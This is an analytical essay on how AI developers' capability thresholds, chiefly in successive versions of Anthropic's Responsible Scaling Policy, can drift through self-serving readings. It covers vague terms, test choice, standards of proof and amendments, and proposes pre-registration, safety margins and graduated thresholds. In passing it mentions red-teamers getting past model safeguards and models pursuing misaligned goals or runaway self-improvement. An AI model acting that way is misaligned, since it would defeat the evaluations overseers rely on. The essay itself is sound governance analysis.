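# Keeping AI safety thresholds from being read to suit the developer

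## How a safety threshold is applied, and how its meaning drifts

A safety framework explains how a company that builds advanced AI models assesses and limits the severe risks its models might pose, such as helping someone make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and other developers now have frameworks too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the promises in these frameworks take an if-then form, in which the developer commits to a particular step if a model reaches a level of ability that the developer described in advance.

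In a safety framework's if-then commitment, the "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" might be tighter security around the model's files, filters that block dangerous requests, or a delay in release. Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The company still describes its policy as voluntary, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

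The developer usually makes the determination, which is the decision about whether a given model has crossed a threshold. Finding that it has brings the developer delay and expense. Thresholds mostly describe abilities in ordinary language, which often leaves room to find that the model has not crossed. This raises the concern of a self-serving reading, in which somebody interprets a vague term in a way that suits them, knowingly or not. Developers do sometimes interpret thresholds in ways that are inconvenient for them. In 2025, several announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

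### From the wording to the safeguard

Before a written threshold leads to a working safeguard, someone has to run a test, interpret the result and determine whether the threshold has been met, and each step involves judgment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is a good example because the company is fairly open in it about where that judgment lies.

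The policy's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. No footnote defines how much help is significant, or whether to compare it with the help available from a library, a search engine or last year's models. Anthropic does answer such questions in footnotes to the threshold for novel weapons. There, the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the scarce specialists whom a model would have to replace number in the hundreds.

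*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that many developers' frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with people working without AI. Each new model can then appear to add little danger while the total danger grows. The paper also criticizes developers for not specifying whether the assumed user is a novice or an expert attacker.

No company can run the experiment that the weapons threshold describes, so it uses a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for the capability, such as a set of questions about laboratory procedure. Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its reasons date from 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or raise the alarm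 too early, and that its most accurate tests kept changing. Those problems are real, but the developer still ends up choosing the test after it already has the model.

The result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed if testers let it reason step by step or keep the best of many attempts. In an October 2024 self-review, still posted on the web page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In one domain, its tests had also not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy then called for. This margin is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous, and the original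 policy had set it at a factor of six in scale. The revised policy dropped the figure because Anthropic did not think the science of testing was mature enough to support one. Results are also hard to interpret when a test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to show differences between them. Full marks on such a test can mean that a model is near the threshold or far beyond it.

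Anthropic's experts then gather the evidence into a Risk Report, a periodic public document that explains the company's risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, review the report and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The policy also makes the officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer therefore decides what a threshold means and also signs off the report on whether a model has crossed it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally see the decision afterwards.

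Even when a developer admits that a model has crossed a threshold, what it must do next is still open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise not to deploy a model that has reached one of its critical thresholds until "appropriate safeguards" are in place, and Amazon judges what is appropriate. Beside each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

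### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a definition can reduce this room for interpretation. The threshold matters because an AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The policy counts it as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons probably related to automated research.

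"Dramatic" is vague on its own, so the policy ties it to a doubling of the pace, with one year bringing as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. Because gains multiply, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth. Suppose a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Effective scale then grows ninefold, and a year at double the pace would have to bring something like 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

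The threshold's wording still includes "significant", "substantial", "plausible" and "likely", and these words mattered within months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that they had not. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that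 much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had "multiple plausible interpretations".

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in an amended prospectus for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the policy allows for a doubling that the company can "observe or expect".

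The definition shifted the argument from what "dramatic" means to which baseline to use and how to read a trend, where an outsider with access could quantify the disagreement. Anthropic also ended up declaring that the threshold had been crossed, which we would not expect if it were simply acting in its own interest. But the declaration rests on forecasts, and it has not published enough of them for anyone else to redo the analysis.

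### Four routes of drift

A threshold can weaken through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In most cases, the developer narrows a term, chooses the favourable test, requires stronger proof that the threshold has been crossed, or amends the text.

Narrowing a term means reading it so that fewer models fall under it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a clarification. That condition is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the speed of progress. Outsiders cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic had intended this meaning all along, but they can see that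 it made a choice. They could not see this when American officials adopted a secret reading of the word "relevant" in surveillance law.

A developer can also leave a threshold's wording unchanged and choose a favourable test. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for measuring autonomy with an updated evaluation, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. The company believed the new evaluation was stronger, and it may well have been. But outsiders cannot tell whether a replacement test is better or easier unless somebody compares it with the original.

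The standard of proof is less visible than either, and probably matters more as evidence gets less clear. A framework can require stronger safeguards unless the developer shows that a model is safely below the threshold, or only once the developer finds that the model is above it. The two rules give different answers only when the evidence is unclear. METR thought it plausible but on balance doubtful that the July models had crossed the threshold, so the first rule would have required Anthropic to treat them as over it, and the second would not. Anthropic's own texts contain both approaches. The 2024 version required an affirmative case that models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. Version 3.4 counts the automated-research threshold as met "if we determine" that its conditions hold, though it softens this by asking only that the role of automation be plausible. A developer can move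 from the first standard to the second without changing the text, by asking for another study before it accepts that a model has crossed the threshold.

Amending the text is the most open of the four. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would trigger stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made this a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had first described required the stronger safeguards. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reminds readers who had taken Anthropic's commitments as binding that the company could always revise them. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026.

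These routes are connected, because a precise term is hard to narrow by interpretation, so pressure to narrow it tends to lead to an amendment. The definition of doubling changed in April 2026, and the threshold changed again in July, when Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count as a crossing even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to put into testable terms. That reason is respectable, but the change also left fewer situations that would count as a crossing.

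### Why drift needs no bad faith

A threshold's meaning can drift without anyone lying. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes the factors people think they should consider when making a judgment from those they want to consider but know they should not. Justification is elastic because legitimate evidence, when uncertain, allows a range of answers. Within that range, people drift toward the answer they would like, and they can defend the one they reach.

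Puntiroli, Kandul and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the Fog*, measured the effect with 585 British adults. Each participant saw a ring of five beads and silently picked one. The computer then marked a random bead as the target with a striped pattern. Some participants could easily see which bead was the target, but others saw similar patterns on the other beads, which made it hard to identify. Participants reported how many steps, from zero to four, separated their bead from the target, and they earned a bigger bonus for a shorter distance. Nobody could check an individual answer, but honest reports would average 2.0.

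Reports averaged 1.66 steps with a clear target and 1.02 with an ambiguous one, so the gap from the honest figure nearly tripled, from 0.34 to 0.98 steps. The errors tended to increase participants' pay. Innocent confusion cannot explain this, because people who mixed up the beads at random would overstate the distance as often as they understated it. Puntiroli and colleagues count unintentional self-serving mistakes as dishonesty along with deliberate lies, and their design cannot separate the two. Anyone judging a determination from outside has the same difficulty. In later experiments, training some participants to pick out the target reduced the misreporting.

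An experiment with dice more closely resembles choosing a favourable test. Participants earned more for reporting a higher number, and some rolled three times under instructions to report only the first roll. They lied more than people who rolled once, according to *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, and the pattern of their answers suggested that they reported the highest number they had seen. The highest of three fair rolls averages almost 5, compared with 3.5 for a single roll. Seeing the better number seems to have made it easier to claim. A team that runs several tests of the same capability is in a similar position if one result is reassuring.

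Outright invention is much rarer, and most people who bend the truth keep their claims believable. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* reports that only around 2.5% of participants in experiments of this kind claimed the top payoff whatever they had rolled.

The results may not carry over fully to an AI company. The participants were strangers earning small bonuses alone and in private, whereas many people at a company handle a determination, and Anthropic shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees who could object. The stakes are also far larger, though that may matter less than it seems, because earlier research reviewed by Puntiroli and colleagues found that dishonesty depends more on how easily people can distort the facts than on how much they gain. The experiments cannot show that any particular determination was wrong, but they give a reason to expect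 that when the evidence is open to interpretation, errors will tend to favor the answer that benefits the people making the determination.

### What a remedy has to do

Honest staff are therefore not enough to prevent drift, and any safeguard has to change the conditions under which they decide. It can make a convenient interpretation of the threshold harder to adopt, easier to notice, or harder to keep.

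A definition or cut-off that the developer writes down before testing makes a reading that suits the developer harder to adopt. It leaves less room to stretch a judgment, much as the plainly marked target did for the people looking at beads. Published reasons and outside reviewers mostly make such a reading easier to see. That may change little if the developer can ignore the criticism without consequences such as a legal penalty, a lost customer or a public contradiction by a reviewer whom people trust.

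A safeguard can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Anthropic's public log of policy changes shows every amendment, but it would not show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had adopted a narrower reading without changing the text. Strictness also has drawbacks, because a rule with only one possible reading holds a developer to that reading even when it is wrong, and a test that everyone agreed on in advance can miss the danger.

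## Writing a threshold so that others can check it

A developer that wants to prevent readings that suit it can start with the threshold's wording. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what counts, from standards, which leave someone to decide afterwards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court has to decide what was reasonable. In Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" would be a standard on its own, but a doubling of the pace within a year is much closer to a rule.

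Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to do the thinking before any cases arrive. That work is most worthwhile when the same question comes up thousands of times, as it does on the roads, but a developer applies a capability threshold to only a handful of models a year, and each differs from the last. Rules also give wrong answers at the edges, since driving at 110 may be harmless on an empty motorway and driving at 90 may be deadly in fog. For AI, it is worth accepting some wrong answers in return for a text that outsiders can check, even though both points seem to favour standards. Standards work on the roads partly because a neutral court applies them and publishes decisions that later drivers can rely on, whereas an AI developer applies the standard to its own product.

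### What to measure

The drafter also has to decide whether the threshold should describe an ability, a proxy for it or a real-world outcome. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the lower of two thresholds for automated research was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. No single test measures that ability, so Anthropic used a proxy to rule it out. The company considered a model below both thresholds if it could not yet handle a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

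Such a proxy can only rule the capability out. A model that fails half-day tasks cannot do a researcher's job, but one that passes them may or may not be able to, so the developer then has to rely on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling out the entry-level threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

The easiest proxy to check in version 2.2 was elapsed time. A model needed full testing if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted those six months in calendar time because it had no better measure. Outsiders can easily verify that six months have passed, but they learn little about danger from that,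 because six months can bring large improvements or almost none.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way for models to reach the research threshold is to be able to replace the company's researchers at up to five times the staff's cost. For example, models that could do all the work of a $1 billion staff for $4 billion would count. The company therefore cannot argue that such models are too expensive to matter.

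"Fully" and "entire" are also clear words in that definition, but they set a very high bar, because models that could do nine-tenths of the work would not meet it by this route. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, describes a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased internal model scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The policy sets no score for full substitution, so a reader cannot tell how much of the remaining gap that eight-point gain closed.

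The other option is to measure an outcome, the speed of AI progress. Outcomes are harder to dispute than abilities, but the evidence for them arrives late. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that on 26 October the company warned investors it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had already happened. The phrase "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to act before it has the measurements, but its determination would then rest on a forecast.

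### A doubling of what?

A threshold set at double the ordinary pace of progress is only as precise as the estimate of that pace. If an ordinary year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at *k* times that pace multiplies it by *g* to the power *k*. In version 2.2, Anthropic published its estimate of *g*, based on growth between 2018 and 2024. It estimated that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training were worth another threefold. The product is about 35, so twice the pace would mean 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold growth in a year, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The figure for improvements after training was an informal estimate, but because it was published, outsiders could dispute it.

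Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold baseline, which gives 81-fold growth when squared, but only as an example. The policy gives no figure for the real baseline. Growth of 81-fold in a year is exactly twice the baseline pace if the baseline is ninefold, but only 1.24 times the baseline pace if it is 35-fold. Whoever sets the baseline can therefore change the result substantially without changing the word "double".

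Part of the baseline is also hypothetical, since it is the rate Anthropic would "expect" without significant AI contributions. Suppose that extra chips alone would multiply the pace of progress by 1.4, and that automation multiplies it by 1.4 again. The pace is then almost double the baseline if the baseline is the old trend carried forward. But if the baseline already includes the effect of the extra chips, the pace is only 1.4 times the baseline and the threshold is some way off. The policy does not specify which baseline to use.

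Even a clear doubling counts only if it is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. Anthropic doesn't say how large a share is substantial, and in this example the share depends on the order of counting. Automation adds 0.4 to the pace if it is counted before the chips and almost 0.6 if it is counted after them. "Plausible" makes the test easier to meet, since it requires much less than proof. A company could emphasize "plausible" if it wanted to declare a crossing, or "substantially" if it wanted to avoid one.

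Measurements of AI progress are also imprecise compared with the threshold they have to detect. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. In the ninefold example, that interval runs from 17-fold to 729-fold growth a year. The factor of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for an exact doubling, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

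A sharp threshold can make reporting less informative, because it tempts the developer to report which side a model is on and leave out how close it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Readers of the public version learned that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is right, and a developer that uses a numerical threshold should publish its estimate and the range around it.

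### From a ladder to a single threshold

With only one threshold, a small measurement error can decide whether any safeguards apply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had several steps, with stricter requirements for more capable models. When a model passed the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks, Anthropic would start testing for the full research thresholds. By then it aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, the security standard of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of its numbered sets of safeguards. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would require ASL-3 security, which protects against theft of the model by attackers other than states. It would also require an affirmative case, a written argument that identified the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. A model that could dramatically accelerate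 progress would require at least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced both research thresholds with one, set at the level of the old upper threshold. A company whose research runs 1.9 times as fast as the baseline now has the same formal obligations under that threshold as one running at 1.1 times. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. Graduated thresholds would also weaken the motive for a self-serving reading, because less would depend on any one determination.

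The same rewrite changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI notes that in version 3.0 Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause, along with the higher safety levels, which it had never clearly defined. Anthropic also moved protection against theft by states to its recommendations for the whole industry. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused alone, it might fall behind less careful companies and lose its ability to do safety research.

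According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a crossing could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Outsiders could then get a misleading picture of the risk. If declaring a crossing has milder consequences, a company has less reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the research threshold fits this argument. Under version 2.2, the equivalent finding would have required security against theft by states, which Anthropic no longer promises to provide on its own. But one case cannot show that the company would have stayed silent under the old policy, and a prospectus for investors gives it other reasons to be frank about what it expects.

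The declaration also shows a drawback of the change. Zinner reports that in the same filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. In an if-then commitment, the developer is supposed to work out the "then" beforehand. Version 3.4 does keep some consequences. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development activity, and it must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and is "significantly redacted". It also promises to delay development as needed if it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic decides whether the redactions are significant and whether the evidence is clear, so the room for interpretation is now in the consequences rather than the threshold.

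GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite. It thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, since breaking the commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies deployment will not cause the same reaction. GovAI also worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs, without adopting the reports Anthropic introduced to compensate.

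GovAI became more positive about the new policy after a closer look, particularly because it expected the Risk Reports and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, to make Anthropic more transparent. Both still rely largely on the company's own account, however. GovAI was also less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause in a footnote to the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks, which GovAI preferred. Existing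 safeguards also stayed in place, and Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopted at comparable cost.

This is a good defence of removing the pause, but it does not justify dropping the affirmative case for models that could replace entry-level researchers. That case was a written argument, and producing it would have been much less of a burden than halting development, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed the threshold. GovAI points out that Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case, although its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. GovAI also suggests modest commitments that Anthropic could have added without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Such consequences might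 give a threshold some force without making the company afraid to say that it has been crossed.

### When an amendment is a clarification

Developers have to be able to amend their thresholds, since a framework from 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But a series of defensible amendments can add up to a large change. The escape clause in Anthropic's policy began in the first version as an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI recounts that the second version broadened it to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 turned the exception into part of the policy's basic structure, so that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises more only if competitors provide them or it has a clear lead.

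One way to tell a clarification from a change is to look for a model that would meet one wording but not the other. By this test, the revision of Anthropic's biological threshold looks like a change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered AI systems that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use novel weapons. Version 3.3, from May 2026, instead covers only models that could stand in for scarce specialists throughout the process, from design to deployment. A model that saved an expert team half its time but could not replace any of its leading specialists could well have met the April threshold in version 3.1, but would not meet the current one.

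Mowshowitz considers the new scenario a reasonable main threat but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path. But the amendment also widened the threshold. The April version applied to weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while a footnote in the current version includes events comparable to COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon of that scale would meet only the newer definition. The amendment therefore both narrowed and widened the threshold, and the net effect depends on which kind of model is developed first.

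Anthropic has described this change in different ways. On its policy page, it wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision in the safety document for Claude Opus 4.8. The change was a revision, because a reader who had only the April text could not have worked out the May text from it. Calling it a clarification has some merit, though, because version 2.2 had already used a similar idea. Its upper threshold for weapons involved raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme.

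The threshold for known weapons changed with less notice. Under version 2.2, Anthropic compared a model's help with what attackers could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. It also kept a confidential list of specific capabilities of concern, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes. The version 3.0 threshold contained no comparison and covered only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic may still make the same comparison internally, but it is no longer required to, and without a fixed year the baseline could shift to whatever models are already on sale.

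Changes to the research threshold are easiest to follow side by side.

| Version | What has to advance at double the pace | Baseline | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model | Average for 2018–2024, about 35-fold a year | No condition |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress" | 2018–2024 | No condition |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | Rate expected without significant AI contributions | The trend "could lead" to it |
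| 3.4 (July 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | The expected rate, and also the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI contributions | The trend "seems likely to lead" to it |

The April amendment clarified which kind of doubling Anthropic meant, but it also replaced a historical period that anyone could look up with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. In its public note on the change, Anthropic did not mention the new baseline and said the updates did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes". Readers who want to know what happened to a threshold therefore have to compare the versions themselves, which they can do because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies.

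An example shows what changed in July. Suppose that progress without AI tools would have slowed to threefold growth a year, and that AI keeps it at the ninefold rate of earlier years. Ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth in one, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. That would satisfy the April test for a doubling but fail the July test, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that such a trend may continue without running away. The argument is sound if the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But AI would account for half of the progress in this example, and the company would depend heavily on systems that it might not fully understand. A lower threshold could have covered this case, but the February rewrite did not keep one.

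The timing of an amendment is also evidence of whether it was made to suit the developer. Anthropic removed the entry-level research threshold two weeks after writing that it was becoming difficult to rule out. Its July amendment took effect on the 8th, and METR found it plausible that, as of a week later, Anthropic's models had crossed even the stricter version. This timing doesn't prove a motive, because a threshold gets the most attention when models come close to it, so honest drafters will also find its faults then. Anthropic also declared in November that it had met the stricter version, and it gave each revised threshold a section in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. A company that was simply trying to put the threshold out of reach would not have done either of these things. Still, amendments made when models are close to a threshold deserve more suspicion than others, for the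 same reason that people misreport more when the evidence is unclear.

Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they loosen them too easily, especially when a release is pending, and that a commitment means little unless the developer will accept some disadvantage to keep it after changing its mind.

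Anthropic's current procedure does little to raise that bar. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a threshold can change without advance public notice. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to try to clarify any unintended ambiguity in the next update, but version 3.4 does not repeat that promise. A developer could make its amendments much easier to judge by assessing the next model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the amendment changed the result for that model and, if so, what the new wording had allowed.

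## Fixing the tests and cut-offs before the results are known

A developer can word a threshold carefully and still choose the test, the testing effort and the pass mark after seeing how the model performs. Pre-registration removes that choice by having the developer record its tests, cut-offs and analysis before anyone knows the results, so that other people can later compare the record with what it did. Medical researchers began doing this on a large scale in the early 2000s and psychologists followed, and the evidence from these fields on how well it works is rather mixed.

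### What the plan has to settle

A team testing a model against Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would first have to write down what "significantly help" means. It might compare the model's users with science graduates who have a search engine but no AI, and call the help significant if twice as many of the model's users produce a workable laboratory plan. Others might prefer a different comparison or a smaller increase, but they could argue for it before anyone knows which interpretation would suit the developer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling thresholds when the evaluation is designed, so that experts are not still debating them when the results come in.

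The next things to fix are the test's tasks, their number, their format and their scoring. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, asks for a public record before anyone builds the test that includes the criteria for including and excluding tasks. Otherwise, a team that writes forty tasks and keeps twenty can unintentionally make the test much harder.

The plan also has to say how hard the testers will try to raise the model's score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but scores 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. If the cut-off were 50%, the testers' effort would decide whether the model crossed it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied this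 effort to training cost, counting a model as dangerous if it could reach the relevant ability with extra techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training. A minimum level of effort works better than an exact procedure because testers should be free to try harder, as long as they report their highest score.

Testers also need a rule for counting refusals, since a model trained to be harmless may decline a task that it could do. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can easily choose after the fact whether to exclude refusals, retry them or count them separately. Suppose a model solves 5 tasks out of 20, fails 10 and refuses 5, and the cut-off is 30%. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 25%, which is below the cut-off. If the testers exclude them, it scores 5 out of 15, or 33%, which is above it.

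### Twenty tasks and a safety margin

Suppose the threshold is the ability to solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a model has exactly that ability. The developer tests it on 20 tasks and treats a score of 10 or more as a crossing. The model will score below 10 by chance about 41% of the time. If the developer has three such sets of tasks and may rely on whichever it likes, the chance that at least one score falls below 10 is 1 − 0.59³, or about 80%. The developer then only needs a reason to trust the set with the lowest score, and with tests this new there will usually be one.

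Choosing the set in advance brings the risk back down to 41%, which is still far too high. A safety margin reduces it further. If the developer acts when the model solves 6 tasks, it misses the dangerous model about 2% of the time, and even picking the best of three sets would raise that to only 6%. The margin also causes false alarms, because a model that truly solves only 20% of such tasks will reach 6 about one time in five.

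| Test and cut-off | Misses a model that solves 50% | Flags a model that solves 30% | Flags a model that solves 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, act at 10 | 41% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 20 tasks, act at 8 | 13% | 23% | 3% |
| 20 tasks, act at 6 | 2% | 58% | 20% |
| 100 tasks, act at 40 | 2% | 2% | Almost never |

A developer that complains about false alarms can therefore reduce them by writing more tasks. With 100 tasks, it can be as cautious as in the third row and rarely stop a harmless model. These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters. If many of them depend on the same skill, 100 tasks may give only as much information as 20 or 30 independent ones.

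In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous answers out of a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register, before testing, the rate of harmful behaviour they intend to detect, the types of harm, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing none. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. A team that has to register its target rate will find out whether it has planned too few attempts before it reports that it saw no dangerous answers.

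A margin also has to cover the time between tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so a model could reach a threshold before the next round. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test a model during training each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and tried to set the alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model that only just avoided the alarm would then be at about two-thirds of the danger point by the next test.

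Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin a year later, and was probably right that the science could not support a precise figure. But it seems better to write down a rough margin than to leave it unwritten, because outsiders can then see when the developer changes it.

### When tests disagree or stop working

A developer usually has several kinds of evidence, and they often point in different directions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample rule for combining them. The imaginary developer in its example raises a model's risk level if at least three of five things happen:

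1. The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
3. Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
5. Most of an expert panel thinks that it needs stronger safeguards.

The choice to require three positive results matters as much as any individual cut-off. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold and each of five independent tests has a 59% chance of a positive result, as with the 20 tasks and no margin. The model is then judged to have crossed the threshold 99% of the time if one positive result is enough, 66% if three are required, and 7% if all five are. A developer that publishes five cut-offs but no rule for combining them leaves most of the decision open.

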